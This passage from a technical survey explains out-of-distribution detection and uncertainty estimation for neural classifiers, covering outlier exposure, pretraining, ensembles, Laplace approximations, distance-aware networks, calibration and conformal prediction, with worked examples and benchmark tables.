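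In other fields, the features can lack the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. *MOOD* (2026) is a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials. In three of its five tasks, even a classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD features had an AUROC of about 0.50, so those features contained no usable signal. In the other two, the AUROC reached only 0.60.

### Training on outliers

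Outlier exposure gives the network OOD examples during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. The loss becomes

L = average of −log p(y | x) over ID examples + α · average of −(1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x′) over outliers,

where K is the number of classes, x′ is an outlier and α sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, its value for an outlier is then log 10 ≈ 2.30. If the network instead gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the value is about 6.12. The noise training from the section on distant inputs works the same way, except that outlier exposure normally uses real photographs.

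Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with photographs from 597 other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most of their collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look quite different from photographs.

But the network also became less accurate on CIFAR-10 itself. On pictures of the same classes from other collections, or with added noise and blur, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. These images have undergone covariate shift, so the network should still classify them correctly. It seems to have learned to assign low confidence to unusual pictures in general. The result comes from one small network and one set of outliers, and the noise images in the earlier section caused no loss of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The loss may therefore depend a good deal on which outliers the developer uses.

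Another option is to give the classifier an extra class called "other" and train it on examples of that class. Li and colleagues call this the most natural remedy, and it at least makes the network learn the distinction the developer cares about. They trained a network on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but it often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

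Both methods work best when the outliers in training resemble those in use, so benchmarks can exaggerate the benefit. Zhang and colleagues note that the first version of OpenOOD allowed the same classes to appear in both the training outliers and the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps the two sets of classes separate.

### Gains from pretraining

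The strongest results for these detectors come from large networks pretrained on huge image collections and then adapted to a task. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on one such network, EVA02-L. The best score for each test collection gave an FPR@95 of 1.2% on photographs of plants, 5.8% on a varied set of other objects, and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. In the earlier table of 14 networks, the lowest ImageNet-OOD figure for any logit score was about 45%.

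Part of this improvement probably comes from familiarity with the test classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that EVA02-L also trained on. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, though their ordinary accuracy was hardly different. This familiarity can still help in practice, because a network that has seen more kinds of objects will meet fewer unfamiliar ones. But better detection of familiar classes is weak evidence of how the network would handle something new to it. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic because they use the best of 21 scores for each collection, and a developer could not have known in advance which score would be best.

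Increasing a network's size alone improves detection slowly. Li and colleagues' largest network was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, but its oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary detector did worse. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, the best FPR@95 was 80.2% for a ResNet50 with 26 million parameters and 64.4% for a model with 6.7 billion. Those pictures are an unusually hard test because people had already mistaken them for the known classes.

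Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. Among the 54 networks, detection improved with accuracy at first, but the two were less closely related above about 75% accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection first improved and then got worse as accuracy increased.

### Where the benchmarks stand

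OpenOOD has become the standard benchmark for comparing these scores on image classifiers. The table shows AUROC for four of the scores on its two CIFAR benchmarks, as reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026).

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
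| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| kNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the ten-year-old baseline, is still competitive. Detection is harder when there are more known classes. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, MSP and energy scores were slightly worse at detecting far-OOD images, which are supposedly easier, than near-OOD images.

On ImageNet-1K, the gap between near and far out-of-distribution inputs is much wider. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a vision-language detector with an AUROC of 0.967 on textures. On NINCO, a hand-checked collection of unseen classes, its AUROC was 0.842 and its FPR@95 was 60.9%. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its own method had an average FPR@95 of 39.2% on a small vision transformer, compared with 57.9% for MSP. The method's FPR@95 was still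 70.0% on SSB-hard, the most difficult of the five collections.

OpenOOD also has a full-spectrum test, in which the detector has to accept altered pictures of known classes and flag pictures of new classes. Zhang and colleagues found this significantly challenging for every method they tried. Errors in the benchmarks add to the uncertainty. Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark, far below chance, because the "unseen" class had been in the training data. When he retrained the network without that class, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

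### Does CORE answer the critique?

CORE (confidence and orthogonal residual) had the best average AUROC of the 17 scores that Yang and colleagues compared. It splits the feature vector into two parts. One points along the weights of the predicted class and determines that class's logit. The rest, called the residual, is at right angles to those weights. Residuals from images of the same class tend to point in similar directions, even though they do not affect that class's logit.

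CORE therefore compares an input's residual with the average residual of training images in the predicted class. It measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It then puts this cosine and the energy-based confidence on a common scale and adds them.

In the cat-dog example, a typical cat's residual is (0, 1, 0), which matches the cat average exactly, so its cosine is 1. The second aeroplane has the same logits, but its residual is (0, 1, 3) and its cosine is only 0.32, so CORE can detect it even though energy did not. The first aeroplane's cosine is −1. The fox's cosine is 1, the same as a typical dog's, so CORE still does not detect it.

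CORE's average AUROC across 40 pairings of ID and OOD data was 0.849, compared with 0.836 for the next-best method, a version of the Mahalanobis score, and 0.806 for energy. More usefully for a developer, its average was at least 0.808 on all five combinations of network and training set, whereas several other scores did worse than chance on at least one.

This answers part of the critique. Li and colleagues had found that adding MSP and Mahalanobis scores together helped only for some networks and datasets. CORE suggests that a more careful combination can be fairly dependable. But it still relies on ID data alone for information about OOD inputs, and its average FPR@95 was 59.2%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it gets worse when the new classes are very close to the known ones, which is essentially the point Li and colleagues made with the dogs. Yang and colleagues consider this limitation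 unavoidable for any method that compares inputs with the known classes.

### Ten thousand inputs

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%, close to CORE's average. The detector catches 40 of the OOD inputs and accepts the other 60. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 |
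| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 7.5% of the flagged inputs are OOD. Among the accepted inputs, the OOD share falls from 1% to about 0.6%, so relying on the accepted answers is only slightly safer than before.

A better score would catch more of the OOD inputs but would not reduce the false alarms, because the threshold fixes those at 5% of the ID inputs. Accepting 99% of the ID inputs would reduce the false alarms to 99 but let more OOD inputs through, and FPR@95 does not measure how many.

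Whether the detector is worth using depends on what happens to the flagged inputs. If a person spends a minute on each, checking all 535 takes almost nine hours and finds 40 OOD inputs, compared with about five if the 535 were chosen at random.

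## Do Bayesian methods, ensembles and distance-aware networks help?

Ensembles and Bayesian methods usually detect unfamiliar inputs somewhat better than a single ordinary network, and distance-aware networks aim for a similar benefit with less computation. The gains can be large for inputs extremely far from the training data but are modest for realistic images. All three depend on how networks behave where there are no training examples, which the training data do not determine.

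### Disagreement as a signal

The section on continuity described two cat-dog networks with the same training loss. At x = 10, far from all the training animals, one gave "dog" a probability of almost 1 and the other gave 0.5. A developer would see nothing odd in the first network's output without comparing it with the second's. Bayesian methods and ensembles make this comparison across many models that fit the training data about equally well. If the models disagree about an input, the data probably do not determine its label.

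Entropy makes this precise. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats when two classes are equally likely (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For several models,

H(average prediction) = average H(each model's prediction) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part, which remains even if we know which model is correct. The mutual information estimates the epistemic part, and it is zero when all the models make the same prediction. The table shows this calculation for two models and three photographs.

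| Photograph | First model (cat, dog) | Second model (cat, dog) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairless cat | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Blurred cat | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Fox | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50:50 for both cats, so a score based on the average cannot distinguish them, but mutual information can. Mutual information does not flag the fox, because both models have learned to classify it as a dog.

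### Where the models come from

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights. It then updates the prior with the training data to get a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data well. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so practical methods approximate it or replace it with something simpler.

Deep ensembles are the simplest replacement. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training about five copies of a network and averaging their probabilities. Each copy sees the whole training set but starts from different random weights and gets the examples in a different order. Giving each copy its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse.

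Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction, so that repeated runs on the same input give different answers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that this approximates a posterior, because a posterior has to depend on the data and developers often choose the dropout rate without using the training data. They think it is more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this sharing makes the members' predictions correlated and causes the method to underestimate uncertainty on OOD inputs.

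The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network and places a bell curve over its weights, centred on their trained values. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would raise the loss sharply, and wide where the data hardly constrain them. The last-layer version does this only for the final layer and keeps the features fixed.

### Confidence at great distance

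With two classes, the last-layer Laplace approximation replaces the difference between the logits, μ · z, with approximately

μ · z / √(1 + (π/8) zᵀΣz),

where z is the feature vector, μ holds the trained weights and Σ is their covariance. The more uncertain the weights are in the direction of z, the closer the result is to zero, and the closer the prediction is to 50:50.

Suppose the only feature is x, and its weight has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. At x = 1, the ordinary network gives "dog" a probability of 0.881, and the Laplace version gives 0.845. At x = 10, the ordinary network gives a probability of almost 1, while the Laplace version gives 0.959. The Laplace probability never exceeds 0.961, however large x becomes, because the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio stays at 2.

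Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove a general version of this for two-class ReLU networks, using the approximation above. An ordinary ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, but with a bell curve over the last layer's weights, its limit is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)).

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), and λ_min is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are most certain. The theorem does not guarantee that this limit is low. If λ_min in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, the limit would differ from 1 by less than one trillionth.

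The proof does not cover three or more classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested those cases experimentally, using ordinary photographs and noise images scaled by a factor of 2,000. The table gives the AUROC with the top probability as the score.

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.919 | 0.927 |
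| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | Noise × 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 |

On CIFAR-10, the method turned a nearly useless detector of distant noise into a perfect one, but it barely changed the results for real photographs. It failed on handwritten digits, where the average confidence on distant noise was still 99.9%. A version that covered all layers reduced this to 55.6%.

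The developer also has to choose the variance of the prior. A larger variance lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but also on familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the value that best combined accurate, confident predictions on ID images with uncertain predictions on random noise. Their choice therefore relied on an assumption about OOD inputs, though a fairly weak one.

A follow-up by the same three researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), makes the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes as distance grows. It adds a variance that grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation eventually outgrows the mean. If we add 0.1x³ to the variance of the logit in the example, the probability of "dog" is 0.842 at x = 1, 0.904 at x = 10 and 0.579 at x = 1,000, so the prediction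 becomes cautious only at a large distance. The method works on an already trained Bayesian network and leaves its mean logits unchanged.

### Tests under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods at more realistic distances from the training data, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions got stronger, but ensembles held up best. Increasing the size of an ensemble from five networks to 50 improved the results little.

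They also trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested them on posts about ten other topics. Only the ensembles were consistently more uncertain about the new topics. Two methods that treated just the last layer as uncertain did worse than an ordinary network on both text and images. This does not contradict the Laplace results, because those two methods used different approximations and nobody had tuned them on noise, but it suggests that making a network partly Bayesian is not enough by itself.

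The ranking of methods varied by dataset. Variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights during training, did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet.

Newer comparisons mostly agree about ensembles. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested how well their uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers. Deep ensembles did best, and dropout sampling came second with an AUROC of 0.884. The average mutual information between dropout runs, which measures how much they disagree, rose from 0.022 on CIFAR-10 images to 0.088 on heavily distorted ones and 0.122 on house numbers. BatchEnsemble uses fewer resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights, but those members barely disagreed on any of the three image sets.

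*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An ensemble of three classifiers performed best overall, while dropout improved only OOD detection. To save computation, the three classifiers shared one pretrained network, so this is a weaker test of ensembles than training three networks separately.

### Is disagreement really the reason?

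Ensembles work fairly well, but disagreement among their members may not be the reason. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between them. Both were higher on OOD images. But when ID and OOD images had the same average uncertainty, the variance was also nearly the same. The disagreement therefore added little information about whether an image was OOD beyond what the individual networks' uncertainty already provided.

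Abe and colleagues also found that one larger network could match an ensemble of four smaller ones, and that the two improved on many of the same images. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no benefit under strong distortion. The results may differ because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that performed as well as the ensemble. Their OOD images were new or distorted pictures of the known classes, so the study doesn't show whether disagreement between ensemble members helps with unseen classes.

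Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains this by considering an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. For example, if two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and two predict (0.1, 0.9), the mutual information between the four is 0.368 nats. If we pair each network with one of the opposite kind and average each pair, both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5), and the mutual information between the pairs is zero even though the networks within each pair still disagree.

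Kirsch trained 24 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in this way. As the groups got larger, the mutual information on house numbers collapsed and the AUROC fell slowly. He suggests that wide networks average over many internal parts in a similar way. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information did fall as the networks got wider, but the AUROC for detecting clothing pictures rose slightly. Lower mutual information therefore doesn't always make detection worse, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. However, a threshold chosen for a small network may never flag anything in a large one.

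Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large image classifiers, including vision transformers, into diverse sub-models. He calls his explanation a hypothesis, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

### Feature collapse

The fox in the previous section had the same features as an average dog, so the last-layer Laplace approximation would give both the same uncertainty. This is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps dissimilar inputs to the same features.

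Collapse is harmful when an unfamiliar input lands among the familiar ones, but it can help when unfamiliar inputs land together somewhere else. Huang and colleagues showed that the features of unfamiliar inputs barely move during training, and they used this to build a detector. They took the average features of random noise images as a reference point and measured how far each input was from it. In a network trained to recognise faces, the images nearest that point were not faces, those further away were poor-quality faces, and the furthest were clear ones. The fox is a problem because it resembles dogs so closely that training moves its features too.

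Distance-aware networks try to prevent the harmful kind of collapse. They require the feature function h to satisfy

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The upper limit is the Lipschitz bound from the section on continuity. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart.

Residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, can provide both limits. If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, each block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation keeps c small by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches vectors too much. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, though. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold.

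A network with fewer features than an image has colour values cannot satisfy the lower limit for every possible image. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 features, so it loses some differences between possible images. At best, a network can preserve distances between the images that actually occur.

### A last layer that measures distance

Preserving distances is only useful if the last layer uses them. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) therefore uses a Gaussian process as its last layer. This is a probability distribution over functions whose uncertainty grows away from the training examples. With one noiseless example and standard settings, the variance is 0 at the example, 63% of its maximum at a distance of 1, and 98% at a distance of 2. Adding examples elsewhere does not reduce the variance much.

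DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) works more like the radial basis function network described in the section on distant inputs. It learns a centre for each class and scores an input by how close its features are to the nearest centre. It uses a training penalty, instead of spectral normalisation, to discourage the output from changing too little or too much as the input changes.

*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition of distance awareness that Liu and colleagues proposed with SNGP. A model is distance-aware if some summary of its prediction increases with the average squared distance between the input and the ID data. Taken literally, this definition can make an empty gap between two classes count as more familiar than a typical member of either class. If cats are spread evenly between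 −3 and −1 and dogs between 1 and 3, the average squared distance is 4.3 at 0, in the gap, and 8.3 at 2, in the middle of the dogs. A Gaussian process avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends mainly on nearby examples.

The choice of distance matters more than how well the network preserves it. Adding 0.1 to every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1, moves a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog a Euclidean distance of 5.5. Replacing the dog's muzzle with a fox's might change an 8-by-8 patch by 0.3 per value, which moves the photograph 4.2. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would therefore rate the brightened dog as more unusual than the dog with a fox's muzzle.

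A Gaussian process alone does not guarantee good detection. Kristiadi and colleagues put one on top of ordinary networks without trying to preserve distances. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.986. With CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.788 to 0.631. Popescu and colleagues built Gaussian processes into every layer of a network that outlines tissue in brain scans, and limited how far each layer could stretch distances. The network detected scans with tumours better than earlier Bayesian networks did, and its accuracy on healthy brains approached that of a standard network.

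The main attraction of distance-aware networks is that they need only one network and one run per prediction, as the table shows.

| Method | Networks to train | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Usually 5 to 10 | One for each network |
| Dropout sampling | 1 | Often 30 to 130 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus a short fitting step | 1, plus extra work in the last layer |
| SNGP and DUQ | 1, with extra constraints | 1 |

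In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, fitting the last-layer Laplace approximation to CIFAR-10 took 23 seconds. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and at least 100 seconds for the versions covering every layer. Last-layer Laplace therefore requires the least extra computation for a developer who already has a trained network, since SNGP and DUQ require training a new one.

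### Does more data remove the signal?

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the ID data grow. With unlimited data, they argue, the posterior collapses onto one set of weights and the uncertainty falls to zero. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure of being OOD, no input could then be OOD, but a cat-dog classifier trained on a billion photographs can still receive a picture of an aeroplane.

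They showed this with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They took the features of a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to an ordinary network's.

The one-feature example behaves the same way. The variance of a weight is typically inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a hundred times more data would reduce it from 1 to 0.01. The probability of "dog" at x = 10 would then rise from 0.959 to almost exactly 1. Kristiadi and colleagues' bound depends on the same variance, so it also weakens as the training set grows.

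This happens because a last layer with fixed features is a very restricted model. Once the data determine its weights, they determine its output everywhere, even where there are no data. A more flexible set of models need not behave like this. The two networks at the start of this section give practically the same predictions between −3 and 3, so no number of cats and dogs in that range could rule out either one. If both remain equally plausible, the mutual information at x = 10 is 0.216 nats, and more ID data will never reduce it.

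So the objection does not defeat the approach in general. But if the data do not favor either network, the uncertainty at x = 10 depends on how much weight the prior gives to each. An ensemble has no explicit prior, and its members are whatever networks training produces. If training always produces the first kind, every member will classify x = 10 as a dog with high confidence, and the ensemble will show no disagreement. More accurate Bayesian inference does not necessarily help either. Popescu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Henning and colleagues in which infinitely wide networks, and finite ones with a much more careful approximation of the posterior, were still unreliable at OOD detection.

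The other half of Li and colleagues' objection, that these methods measure uncertainty about which known label is right, is harder to answer. Every plausible cat-dog classifier might agree that a fox looks like a dog. A developer could add a "neither" class and choose a prior that favours it wherever there are no training examples. This can work, but the developer must decide how far from the training examples that class should begin.

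### What mutual information measures

Mutual information is the amount by which expected log loss would fall if we knew which model was right, not a measure of how unfamiliar the input is. For the hairless cat in the first table, the average prediction is 50:50 and its expected log loss is 0.693. Someone who knew which of the two models was right could use its probabilities and reduce the expected loss to 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the mutual information. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call this avoidable part of the loss the regret.

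The likelihood ratio is the best score for detecting OOD inputs, but it can rank inputs quite differently from regret. A night-time photograph of a dog may be far more likely under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution, but if the network still labels it correctly with the right confidence, the regret is zero. A photograph of a hairless cat is in-distribution but has high regret.

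To measure regret directly, Paplhám and colleagues used image collections in which many people had labelled each picture, and treated the spread of human labels as the true probabilities. They ranked 14 methods by regret and found a largely different order from the ranking by OOD detection. Some methods were near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another. Each ranking stayed stable when they repeated the training, so chance does not explain the difference.

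They also derive the best rule for choosing which inputs to reject. It rejects inputs with a high value of (1 − λ)A + λE, where A is the unavoidable part of the expected loss for an input, E is the regret, and λ is between 0.5 and 1. A developer who wants as few errors as possible among the accepted answers should set λ to 0.5, which rejects both the blurred cat and the hairless one. With λ at 1, the network would accept the blurred cat, because no model could do better on it. Neither setting is designed for the fox, since regret compares a prediction with the best possible one and a cat-dog classifier has no correct label for a fox.

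## What do calibration and conformal prediction guarantee when the data change?

Calibration and conformal prediction give guarantees about averages over one distribution of inputs, which can fail without warning when that distribution changes. Some versions of conformal prediction still work after a shift, but they require either the ratio between the new and old input densities or a steady supply of correct labels.

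### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the correct class and P̂ is the confidence. The probability refers to inputs and labels from a single joint distribution.

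The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The table shows 100 made-up predictions by a network that classifies cats and dogs.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
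|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.085, or 8.5%.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a network is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.7 and 70% of the time at 0.8, each group has a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. When the groups are equally large and share a bin, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

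### One fitted number

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were badly overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logits by the constant T that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labelled examples. This reduced the network's ECE to 1.3%. A more flexible method with about 10,000 parameters overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

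Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also warn that if the network happens to make no errors on a small calibration set, the best temperature is zero, which makes the network completely certain of every prediction.

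With two classes, temperature scaling also cannot change how inputs rank by confidence. If Δ is the gap between the larger and smaller logits, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)), which increases with Δ for any T. In the table above, a temperature of 1.5 changes the confidences from 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to about 0.57, 0.72 and 0.88. The ECE falls from 8.5% to 3.0%, but the ranking stays the same, so a detector that uses confidence as its OOD score has the same AUROC and FPR@95 as before.

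With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, and at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428. According to the paper, only a tiny share of inputs change places like this.

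Good calibration does not guarantee that a network gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A network that gave every input a confidence of 0.8 and was right on 80% of them would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence could not help identify the wrong answers. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found a milder version of this problem in practice, in which one calibration method made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

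### An average over one distribution

Suppose a tenth of that network's inputs start coming from a source on which it is always wrong, such as pictures of aeroplanes. If it also gives these a confidence of 0.8, its overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 80% = 72%. Its confidence is still 0.8 on every input, so the developer cannot notice the change without checking the answers.

The same drop can happen without any unfamiliar inputs. The original 80% might be an average over equal numbers of daytime photographs, where accuracy is 90%, and night-time ones, where it is 70%. If nine tenths of the photographs are now taken at night, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

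A developer who collects labels from the new mixture can fit a new temperature. For a two-class network, T ≈ 1.47 lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.72 and restores calibration. But the aeroplanes also get a confidence of 0.72, although the network is wrong about all of them.

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data share a distribution. Ovadia and colleagues later found that ordinary calibration after training falls short when the distribution shifts.

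Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this on more realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. They trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks. For single networks, adding a few images unrelated to the task, such as textures, to the calibration set worked best. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily better than simpler ones. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were better calibrated before and after the shift, and ensembles also improved calibration.

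Improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on in-distribution images, since a correction that lowers confidence enough for difficult new images may lower it too much for familiar ones.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, outputs a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The split version works with any trained classifier. With 99 calibration examples and an error target of 10%, the steps are:

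1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Score each one, for example as one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A typical cat image with probabilities of 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog gets the set {cat}, while a blurred one with 0.5 for each gets {cat, dog}.

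The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution satisfy this. The score of the new example's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, ignoring ties. That score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or less, so the set contains the correct label with probability 90/100. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the sets are then larger.

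For n calibration examples and an error target α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If α is 10% and n is less than 9, this rank is larger than n, and the set has to include every label.

The 90% is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage of any particular threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also be much lower for some inputs than for others. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage at every individual input. When the predicted quantity is continuous, any method that guaranteed this for all distributions would need intervals of infinite expected length.

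### Coverage after a shift

A network that classifies only cats and dogs can never include the correct label for an aeroplane in its prediction set. If a tenth of the inputs are aeroplanes, coverage falls from 90% to 81% even if nothing else changes. The size of the sets may not reveal the problem, because an aeroplane given probabilities of 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog gets the set {cat}, just like a typical cat.

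Coverage can also fall when every input belongs to a known class. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs were taken in daytime and 10% at night, and the prediction sets contain the correct label for 94% of the daytime photographs and 54% of the night-time ones, so overall coverage is 90%. If daytime and night-time photographs become equally common, coverage falls to 74%.

Tibshirani and colleagues measured this effect on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model to predict loudness from five measurements and built intervals meant to cover 90% of points. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test points. When they resampled the test points to favour certain measurement values, coverage fell to 82.2%, while the intervals stayed the same length.

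*KMM-CP* (2026) calls exchangeability "rarely realistic in practice". A developer cannot verify it for future inputs by looking at the calibration set.

### Reweighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each calibration score by the density ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

so that inputs that have become more common count for more. In the day-night example, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for daytime photographs and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night-time ones, so each night-time score counts nine times as much. If those scores are usually higher, the threshold rises and the sets get larger. With the true weights, coverage in the aircraft experiment returned to 90.8%.

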